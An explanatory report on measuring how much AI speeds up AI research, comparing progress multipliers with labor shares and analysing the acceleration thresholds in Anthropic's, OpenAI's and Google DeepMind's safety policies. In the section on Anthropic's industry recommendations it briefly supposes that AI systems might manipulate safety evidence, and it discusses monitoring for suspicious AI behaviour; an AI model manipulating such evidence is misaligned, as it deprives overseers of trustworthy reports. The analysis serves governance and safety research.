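# The AI R&D progress multiplier: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, as an alternative to labor-share triggers

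## What a progress multiplier measures, and what a labor share measures

An AI R&D progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research and development (R&D). If a developer with AI tools achieves in one month what would take it two months without them, its multiplier is 2. A labor share is the fraction of the research work that AI performs. If AI systems write 90% of a developer's code, the labor share is 90% when work is measured by code.

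Interest in the progress multiplier and the labor share comes from a worry about AI that improves AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two dangers: people understand and control less of the research as AI takes it over, and they have less time to react as new capabilities arrive faster. The most troubling scenarios involve self-acceleration, a feedback loop in which AI progress raises the rate of further AI progress. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to make sure that it could slow AI development later if it had to, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But slowing down would also delay cures and robotic labor, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. This makes it appealing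 to use a trigger, a measured condition that, once met, calls for a set response such as a review, stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that a meaningful pause would need rules on what conditions start and end it, the newspaper Dawn reported.

A trigger could be based on the share of AI development delegated to AI systems or on how much those systems speed it up. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems" and that this is speeding up its work. Some developers' safety policies already use a speedup as the condition.

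### Algorithmic and aggregate progress

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power, or compute, and partly because better methods, data and software yield the same capability from less compute. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calls the name a bit of a misnomer, since most of the gain may come from better training data.

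Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it combines the gains from larger training runs and better methods in one unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains another with 300 units, using methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given capability. The old methods would have needed 900 units to produce an equally good model, so effective compute has grown ninefold. Aggregate progress is the whole improvement from both sources.

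(The numbers are round but not silly. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, puts the current growth of compute at a tripling every year. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is faster than the example, about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval that runs from twofold to fiftyfold.)

Because these quantities grow by factors, their rates are naturally stated in triplings or doublings per year. The developer in the example went through two triplings in the year, one from the larger training run and one from better methods. If AI assistance doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, better methods contribute two triplings and the larger training run still contributes one, so effective compute rises 27-fold. The multiplier is then 2 for algorithmic progress but only 1.5 for aggregate progress, which rises from two triplings a year to three. A claim that AI has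 "doubled progress" is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker specifies which kind.

The multiplication is less simple than it looks because some improvements in method help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient with runs thirty times larger. A developer that only scales up an existing method can therefore appear to be making algorithmic progress. The measure also depends on how much time engineers get to adapt old methods to a bigger budget. METR (2025) allowed a team about three months in its definition of effective compute.

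### A ratio of two rates, one of them unobserved

The term "AI R&D progress multiplier" came into common use through AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop into superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, defines the multiplier as the number of weeks a leading project would need without AI assistance to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with it. If the project would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

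Kokotajlo and Lifland needed the multiplier to convert human research time into calendar time. For example, they guessed that people working without AI help would need about four years to get from a "superhuman coder" (an AI that beats the best human programmers at the coding in AI research, and is faster and cheap to copy) to a "superhuman AI researcher", which beats the best humans at the whole research job. They put the multiplier at 5 when the coder arrives, which they called "just a guess", and at 25 when the researcher does. In a simulation where the multiplier rose from 5 to 25, the four years shrank to about 0.3.

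Their multiplier covers algorithmic progress only, and neither the project with AI nor the project without it may scale up its compute by much. To get the aggregate multiplier one needs to know what fraction of aggregate progress comes from algorithms. Call the fraction *a* and the algorithmic multiplier *m*. Aggregate progress then runs

*a* × *m* + (1 − *a*)

times as fast as it would without AI, provided that training compute grows at the same rate either way. Estimates of *a* differ a good deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland took it to be about a half. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used two fifths in late 2024 and about two thirds in 2026. On those values, a doubling of aggregate progress requires an algorithmic multiplier of 3, 3.5 or 2.5.

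For any kind of progress, the multiplier is the rate of progress with AI assistance divided by the rate there would be now if researchers had none. Developers can try to measure the first rate by tracking how quickly their models improve. Someone has to estimate the second, called the counterfactual baseline, because it never actually happens.

Progress can also be compared with the historical baseline, the rate observed before AI contributed much to AI research. METR used this baseline in a forecasting study, which described an acceleration in which the progress of a typical year between 2018 and 2024 takes four months, a threefold speedup. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it can be higher or lower than the multiplier. Suppose a developer's algorithmic efficiency used to triple once a year and now triples twice. Progress has doubled relative to the historical baseline. But the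 developer has also hired many more researchers and bought more experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas, as distinct from the final training run), and with those alone it would have managed one and a half triplings, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. Now suppose instead that the easy ideas have run out and the same researchers would manage only half a tripling a year without AI. If they manage one with AI, progress is as fast as it used to be, but the multiplier is 2.

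Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the multiplier against a counterfactual without AI, in which the project's human workforce and compute keep growing along their earlier trends. A company can't change the multiplier by dismissing the people whom AI replaces, because the baseline uses the staff it would have had without AI.

They also had to decide what "without AI" rules out. Researchers may still experiment on AI systems, since otherwise they would have nothing to study, and may still use them in fixed roles such as generating training data. They may not use AI to think of experiments or carry them out. In practice the line is blurry. The problem had already come up with Greenblatt's late 2024 post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which used the AI systems publicly available in January 2023 as its baseline. A commenter pointed out that developers train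 reasoning models with a lot of help from other AI models, which generate data and grade answers. If the baseline forbids that help, the commenter suggested, this training method might fail entirely, which would mean that fairly ordinary models had already more than doubled the value of research labor. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. The commenter then worried that this narrower definition would miss an AI that was mediocre at employees' work but set off very rapid progress by mass-producing training environments.

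At very high values the ratio stops making sense. If AI systems make discoveries that people would never have made, the rate of progress without AI is zero and the multiplier is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they weren't sure how to handle this. A trigger set at a doubling would be reached long before that point.

### Four notions of uplift

When employees of an AI company say that AI makes them "four times as productive", they are usually not talking about the progress multiplier. They are talking about their own work, and even then the phrase has several meanings. Greenblatt separated four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's figures for its Mythos Preview model:

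- *Serial labor acceleration* is the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster, at everything from coding to meetings, to match what they achieve with it. Kwa calls this researcher uplift.
- *Parallel labor acceleration* is the factor by which the staff would have to grow in number, with similarly skilled people and no AI, to match the same achievement.
- *Current work acceleration* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, if the staff had done all the same things.
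- *The fraction of work done by AI* is a labor share, such as the percentage of lines of code that AI writes.

A translator's work can show how a progress multiplier differs from a labor share. By hand, she needs 100 days to translate a novel, 50 to draft it and 50 to revise it. A translation program now produces the draft in minutes, so she delivers the book after 50 days, and nine tenths of its words come from the program. She also has the program translate the novelist's collected letters, which would have taken her another 100 days by hand. She skims them for background and gets very little from them.

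The fraction of work done by AI, counted in words of the finished book, is 90%. Her current work acceleration is 4, because she did in 50 days what would have taken her 200 by hand. But she would never have translated the letters by hand, and they hardly matter. Without the program, she would be about as well off if she worked twice as fast and finished only the novel in 50 days, so her serial labor acceleration is about 2.

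Two translators could each take half the novel, but somebody would have to settle the names, make the voice consistent and smooth over the join. Meeting the same date might therefore take three people, for a parallel labor acceleration of 3. Extra people help less than extra speed wherever one step has to wait for another. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, where productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

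So one program yields 90%, 4, 3 and 2, and all four figures are correct but easy to confuse. For example, someone might infer from the 90% that the human has only a tenth of the work left and must therefore be ten times as fast. That overstates the serial labor acceleration, which is 2, by a factor of five.

None of the four is a progress multiplier either. They concern labor, but AI research also needs compute, and faster staff don't make compute arrive sooner. Greenblatt guesses that a serial labor acceleration of 4 would speed up aggregate progress by a factor of about 1.75. In his 2024 post he preferred the labor measure because he wanted to describe how capable an AI is without having to settle how badly compute constrains research or how much of progress comes from hardware. Those questions are harder to set aside for someone deciding when to slow down, because the answers help determine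 how fast capabilities arrive.

### Ways of counting a labor share

A labor share doesn't require a comparison with an imaginary world without AI, but it depends heavily on the unit used to measure work. In the translator's case, the program's share was 90% in words, half in tasks (it drafted but didn't revise), and close to zero in hours, because it ran for minutes while she worked for 50 days.

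Companies most readily publish figures based on lines of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Lines of code are easy to count, but writing code is only part of research, and a line of a throwaway script counts as much as a line of the training system.

Counting tasks instead requires a list of them. Toner and colleagues describe a small study that split AI research into six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. If AI took over running experiments and analyzing results, its share would be a third if all six kinds were weighted equally, but different weights could change that share. The list can also change. Chan and colleagues expect that people may spend more time checking whether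 AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which would add work that barely existed before.

A labor share measured in hours depends on whose hours are counted. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how human researchers divide their time. OpenAI has reported that by mid-August 2026 its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own. That would give AI about three quarters of all workdays. But as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure adds up the time agents spend running, whatever they get done. An agent that takes all night to do an hour's job raises it. Human hours are ambiguous too, as Greenblatt noted, because a researcher may spend the morning learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do, and it is unclear whether that morning counts as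 the human's work or the AI's.

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share, the percentage of AI R&D spending that goes to compute, which doesn't require classifying anyone's activity. A company that replaces researchers with AI will pay less in salaries and more for the chips that run the AI, so the capital share should rise. But it will also rise if the company buys a bigger cluster for its next training run without automating anything. Chan and colleagues therefore list a companion measure, the division of compute among different R&D activities, since automation could shift compute toward running AI models inside the company.

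## How AI developers' safety policies define an acceleration threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that calls for extra precautions if AI research speeds up enough. To tell whether it has reached such a threshold, a developer needs to know what to measure, what to compare it with, how long the speedup must last and how much of it must come from AI. The three policies differ on these points, and Anthropic has changed its position on several of them.

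### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety policy of this kind, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because it worried that AI systems able to advance AI development might bring new capabilities faster than it could evaluate them.

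In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the test for AI R&D-5 was whether the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate would give 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

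This test compared aggregate progress with a historical baseline that had fixed dates. Its weakness was that the 1,000-fold figure did not distinguish between sources of growth, so a developer that suddenly bought far more chips would have moved toward it without any help from AI.

AI R&D-4 became hard to assess sooner. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its policy that removed the entry-level researcher threshold. The one remaining threshold was for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way.

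Readers soon noticed that the new phrase could mean either a doubling of progress in aggregate capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. A company whose staff work four times as fast would be far past the productivity threshold but, by Greenblatt's guess, short of the capabilities threshold. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in aggregate capabilities.

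That still left open what to compare the doubled rate with. If AI assistance only makes up for good ideas getting scarcer, progress may be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic decided in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, that this situation should not count as reaching the threshold. It reasoned that the steady trend might be expected to continue if a slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the help from AI, whereas the threshold is meant to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Anthropic conceded in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

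### The current text

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026. That version puts the threshold under the heading of automated R&D in "key domains", which include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, because AI systems are probably best at it and it is easier to assess.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. If the research staff cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do the same work for up to five billion would qualify. The condition concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could meet it without replacing anyone.

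This criterion is a labor-share trigger set at 100%. Models that can do only 95% of the research staff's work don't meet it, however much they speed up research. Anthropic relies on the other way of meeting the threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to cover such cases.

For a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. It explains doubling as two years' progress in one, so that a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute would become an 81-fold gain. The doubled rate has to hold against two baselines:

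- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, which is a counterfactual baseline;
- the fastest extended rate it has observed without such contributions, which is a historical baseline.

To cross the threshold, progress must run at twice the higher of two baselines, the fastest extended rate before AI contributed much and the rate Anthropic would now manage without AI. Suppose the first baseline was two triplings of effective compute a year. If Anthropic has since added enough staff and chips to manage three triplings a year without AI, it needs six to cross the threshold, and its progress multiplier is then 2. If ideas have become so scarce that it would manage only one tripling a year without AI, it needs four, because it must also double the old record, and its multiplier is then 4. This text therefore always requires a multiplier of at least 2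 for aggregate progress, and sometimes requires a much higher one.

The footnote defines "extended" progress as progress over at least three model generations, a requirement that applies to the baseline rather than to the acceleration. It prevents one unusually successful model from setting the rate that later progress has to double. The threshold is therefore slightly easier to reach, since the best average over three generations can't be higher than the best single-generation rate. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the doubled rate, and it can base its judgment on expected progress, so the doubling need not have begun.

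It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. This requirement adds little against the counterfactual baseline, because a correct estimate of progress without AI already includes the extra staff and chips. It matters more against the historical baseline, and it would have ruled out the developer who could have passed the 2025 test by buying chips. But plausibility is a low standard of proof, so Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI caused the doubling, or even that it probably did.

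The last condition is that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". If AI tools doubled the pace of research once, but the faster progress did not lead to further acceleration, the threshold would not be met. Of all the conditions, this one comes closest to describing self-acceleration, and judging whether it is met requires a forecast.

Compared with the 1,000-fold figure of 2025, the current text describes the danger better but is harder to check, because it prescribes no yardstick for aggregate capabilities. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance, in high detail, which evaluations will decide whether a developer has passed a threshold. The decision therefore depends largely on how people read "expect", "plausible", "substantially" and "seems likely", and careful readers have already disagreed. METR's *Review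 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged in early November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

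### What crossing Anthropic's threshold sets off

Under the 2025 policy a threshold worked like a gate. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. For AI R&D-5 the safeguards included security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. The company described the whole arrangement as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if it had to. (There was an escape clause in a footnote, in case competitors pressed on without similar safeguards.)

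Anthropic removed the gate in version 3.0. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report another reason. Reaching a higher threshold meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This problem is relevant to any threshold that a company applies to itself.

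The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the acceleration threshold, its own plans are to:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems;
- assess the alignment of its models systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
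- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programs are collectively;
- publish reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

None of these plans involves slowing down, and some of the work began before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, seven months before the declaration, and METR had already reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August report.

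The recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a powerful state. The argument should cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

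Anthropic commits to delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses the acceleration threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if several developers are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It remains free to pause for other reasons and says it would strongly consider doing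 so.

The delay commitments fit awkwardly with the doubling test, because a rate of progress is a property of a company or a field, while "highly capable" is a property of a model. A company can therefore meet the threshold when a particular model does not. A day before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, it published an assessment saying it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. The commitment about having a clear lead applies once a highly capable model is imminent, but the duty to obtain a full external review arises when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions.

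The doubling test is a rule that Anthropic set for itself and can rewrite, as it did twice between April and July 2026. Anthropic calls the policy containing the test a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were sound. Williams and Freund note that policies like this one served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

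### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. This is close to a parallel labor acceleration, since it describes the help as additional people. It doesn't specify how much faster research would go. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at this level.

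The next level, Critical, is for a model that can improve AI recursively, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two indicators. OpenAI's leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a speedup in which the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gave four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks for an ordinary generation.

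At the Critical level, OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This resembles the pause Anthropic gave up, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has settled on a standard. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in a different field, cybersecurity. It gave its Astra model that designation in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. In 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

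Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because of Astra's cyber capabilities rather than self-improvement. The framework's leading indicator is also starting to resemble something OpenAI plans to build. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, the first of the company's three main goals involves building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

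The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, described a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of aggregate progress, tripling their contribution alone would double the total, which matches Anthropic's threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy is worded more loosely. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has sped up AI development so much that progress is "substantially accelerating" relative to historical rates. It reaches a separate automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both levels call for tighter security around the model. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews, previously held before public releases, to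 large-scale deployments inside the company.

### The three thresholds compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Aggregate progress at twice the baseline rate | A model generation in one fifth of the time | "Substantially" faster AI progress |
| Baseline | The higher of a counterfactual and a historical rate | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
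| Duration | No minimum; an expected doubling is enough | Several months | No fixed period |
| Role of AI | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part | The model causes the speedup | People have used the model to achieve the speedup |
| Alternative | Models could replace all research staff, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research scientist | A model could replace any AI research team, at similar cost |
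| Consequence | Security, monitoring and reporting plans; delay in two special cases | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Tighter security; safety review before large internal deployments |

The difference between a twofold and a fivefold speedup is larger than the multipliers suggest, because growth compounds. If effective compute normally triples twice a year, Anthropic's threshold means four triplings a year, or 81-fold growth, and OpenAI's means ten, or nearly 60,000-fold growth. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months' worth of progress at its 2024 pace before the speedup met its threshold.

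The same developer could therefore get different results under different policies. A hypothetical company managed two triplings a year in 2024, its best extended rate before AI helped much. It now manages five, and would manage 2.4 without AI. Its current rate is more than double both of Anthropic's baselines, so it would cross Anthropic's threshold if it also expected the acceleration to grow. That rate is only half of what OpenAI's speedup test requires. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 2.5 times the historical rate is substantial, and would probably decide that it is.

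Only Anthropic's test compares progress with an estimate of what would happen now without AI, so only that test contains a progress multiplier in the strict sense. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare present progress with past progress and indicate AI's role only with the word "cause" or "used". They also need some idea of what would have happened without AI, because a speedup that came from a new data center couldn't be credited to a model, but their policies don't say how to work this out.

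Short of full automation, all three companies look at how fast AI is progressing, which is much harder to measure than lines of code. None uses a partial labor share, so a developer whose AI systems write 90% of its code, or do 90% of its research tasks, has not crossed any of these thresholds for that reason alone. Labor is part of the threshold only where a model could take over the work of a whole team or staff, and in OpenAI's High level, which compares a model's help to that of an assistant.

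## Theory: from faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt guesses that a fourfold serial labor acceleration speeds up aggregate progress only about 1.75 times, because faster staff still have to wait for compute. Anthropic warns in a footnote to its policy that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Calculating the actual speedup requires a model of how labor and compute combine in research, and an estimate of how much of aggregate progress comes from research.

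### From labor to algorithmic progress

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. For AI research the main inputs are the work of the staff and experiment compute. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that they combine roughly like this:

research effort = labor<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labor here means serial labor acceleration, so it equals 1 for staff without AI. Experiment compute equals 1 if the developer has the same amount as it would have had without AI. If staff become four times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, research effort rises to 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.15. Greenblatt assumes algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort, so the algorithmic progress multiplier is also about 2.15.

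A function of this form, with fixed exponents, is called Cobb-Douglas. The two exponents add up to 1, so quadrupling both labor and compute would quadruple research effort. With compute fixed, each doubling of the staff's speed multiplies research effort by only 1.46, so making the staff eight times faster multiplies it by about 3.1.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate such exponents from company budgets. A company that minimizes its costs will shift money between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the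 cost of training models, which would put labor's exponent near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. But spending more on salaries adds researchers rather than speeding them up, and extra speed is worth more than extra headcount, so the exponent for serial labor acceleration is probably higher than labor's share of spending. It is also doubtful that companies growing this quickly are minimizing their costs.

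Even if the exponents are right, the figure of 2.15 applies only at the moment the staff speed up, because Greenblatt explicitly leaves out diminishing returns. If AI assistance made researchers four times as fast overnight and then never improved, they would use up the easier ideas sooner, and progress would gradually slow down again. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues use, steady algorithmic progress requires research effort that keeps growing. Their rough calibration has research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling every year. On those numbers, a one-time 2.15-fold jump in research effort would eventually leave the developer's algorithms about 2.15 times as efficient as they would have been, a lead of about eight months. Progress would then continue at its old rate. AI assistance would have to keep improving to sustain a doubled rate.

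Experiment compute also changes. Kwa considers a developer whose compute grows eightfold over two years while its labor acceleration rises to about 3.5. Labor then contributes a factor of 2 to research effort and compute a factor of 2.55, which multiply to 5.1. Only the factor of 2 counts toward the progress multiplier, because the developer would have bought the chips anyway. Kwa finds this alarming because research could speed up a lot before AI's contribution reached a set threshold.

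AI assistance can also leave less compute for experiments, because AI agents run on chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If agents took over a fifth of the chips that would otherwise have run experiments, a fourfold labor acceleration would raise research effort to 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 0.8<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.94 instead of 2.15. (This correction is unnecessary if the estimate of labor acceleration already allows for the lost experiments.)

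### From algorithmic to aggregate progress

The next step is to allow for training compute, which grows at the same rate with or without AI assistance. If algorithms supply a fraction *a* of aggregate progress, an algorithmic multiplier of *m* gives an aggregate multiplier of

*A* = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*)

With Greenblatt's two thirds for *a* and 2.15 for *m*, the result is about 1.75. Accounting for experiment compute reduces the fourfold speedup of the staff to 2.15, and accounting for training compute reduces it further, to about 1.75.

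Someone who starts from a threshold for aggregate progress needs the same equation solved for *m*:

*m* = (*A* − (1 − *a*)) / *a*

Aggregate progress doubles when *A* is 2. If *a* is two thirds, *m* has to be (2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 2.5. Labor raised to the power 0.55 must then equal 2.5, so the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

In Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain that becomes an 81-fold one, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year. If training compute still triples in the faster year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one, so *m* is 3. The formula gives the same answer, because algorithms account for half of the baseline progress and (2 − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 is 3. With Greenblatt's exponents, the staff would have to work about 7.4 times as fast.

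Doubling the gain instead of the rate is an easy mistake. Twice a ninefold gain is an 18-fold gain, which would require algorithms to improve only sixfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor acceleration of about 2.4 would achieve this, a third of what doubling the rate requires.

Stopping after the first step also makes the threshold look closer than it is. Kwa estimates that Anthropic would reach its threshold at a labor acceleration of about 3.5, which would double algorithmic progress because 3.5<sup>0.55</sup> is about 2. But if algorithms supply two thirds of aggregate progress, the aggregate multiplier would be only about 1.67. Aggregate progress could still double if training compute also began to grow twice as fast, but then a third of the speedup would come from compute.

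The conversion formula assumes that better algorithms help by the same factor whatever the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements have mostly favored large runs, and they work out an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. In that case, AI-assisted research could produce excellent algorithms that add almost nothing until the developer has a bigger cluster to run them on, and the multiplier for aggregate progress would be lower than the formula implies. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

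### How much depends on the exponents

The following table repeats the calculation for the exponents Greenblatt considers plausible. The last two columns show how fast staff would have to work, compared with working without AI, for aggregate progress to double.

| Labor exponent | Algorithmic multiplier at 4× labor | Aggregate multiplier at 4× labor (*a* = 2/3) | Labor acceleration for a doubling (*a* = 2/3) | Labor acceleration for a doubling (*a* = 1/2) |
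|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, a fourfold labor acceleration is more than enough to double overall progress at an exponent of 0.7, but at 0.3 labor would have to speed up by another factor of five. The required speedup varies much more with the exponent than the effect of a given speedup does, because calculating it means raising *m* to the power of 1 divided by the exponent, which is 1.4 at an exponent of 0.7 and 3.3 at 0.3. The highest figure in the table is the least reliable, since Greenblatt expects the formula to hold only while the inputs grow less than about 30-fold.

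### Is compute a bottleneck?

In a Cobb-Douglas function, progress has no ceiling, because fast enough researchers can make up for compute however scarce it is. People who doubt that AI research works this way think ideas eventually have to be tested in large experiments, so beyond some point, cleverer or faster researchers would be left waiting for chips.

Economists express this disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It says how easily one input can replace another. Kwa compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is useless without another right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because people can use either. Economists call the first sort of inputs complements and the second sort substitutes. A function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) covers the whole range:

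research effort = (*w* × labor<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *w*) × compute<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *w* reflects the importance of labor. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, with *w* as labor's exponent. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

To see what difference this makes, set *w* to 0.55 and hold experiment compute fixed:

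| Labor acceleration | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4× | 1.7 | 2.15 | 2.4 |
| 40× | 2.2 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

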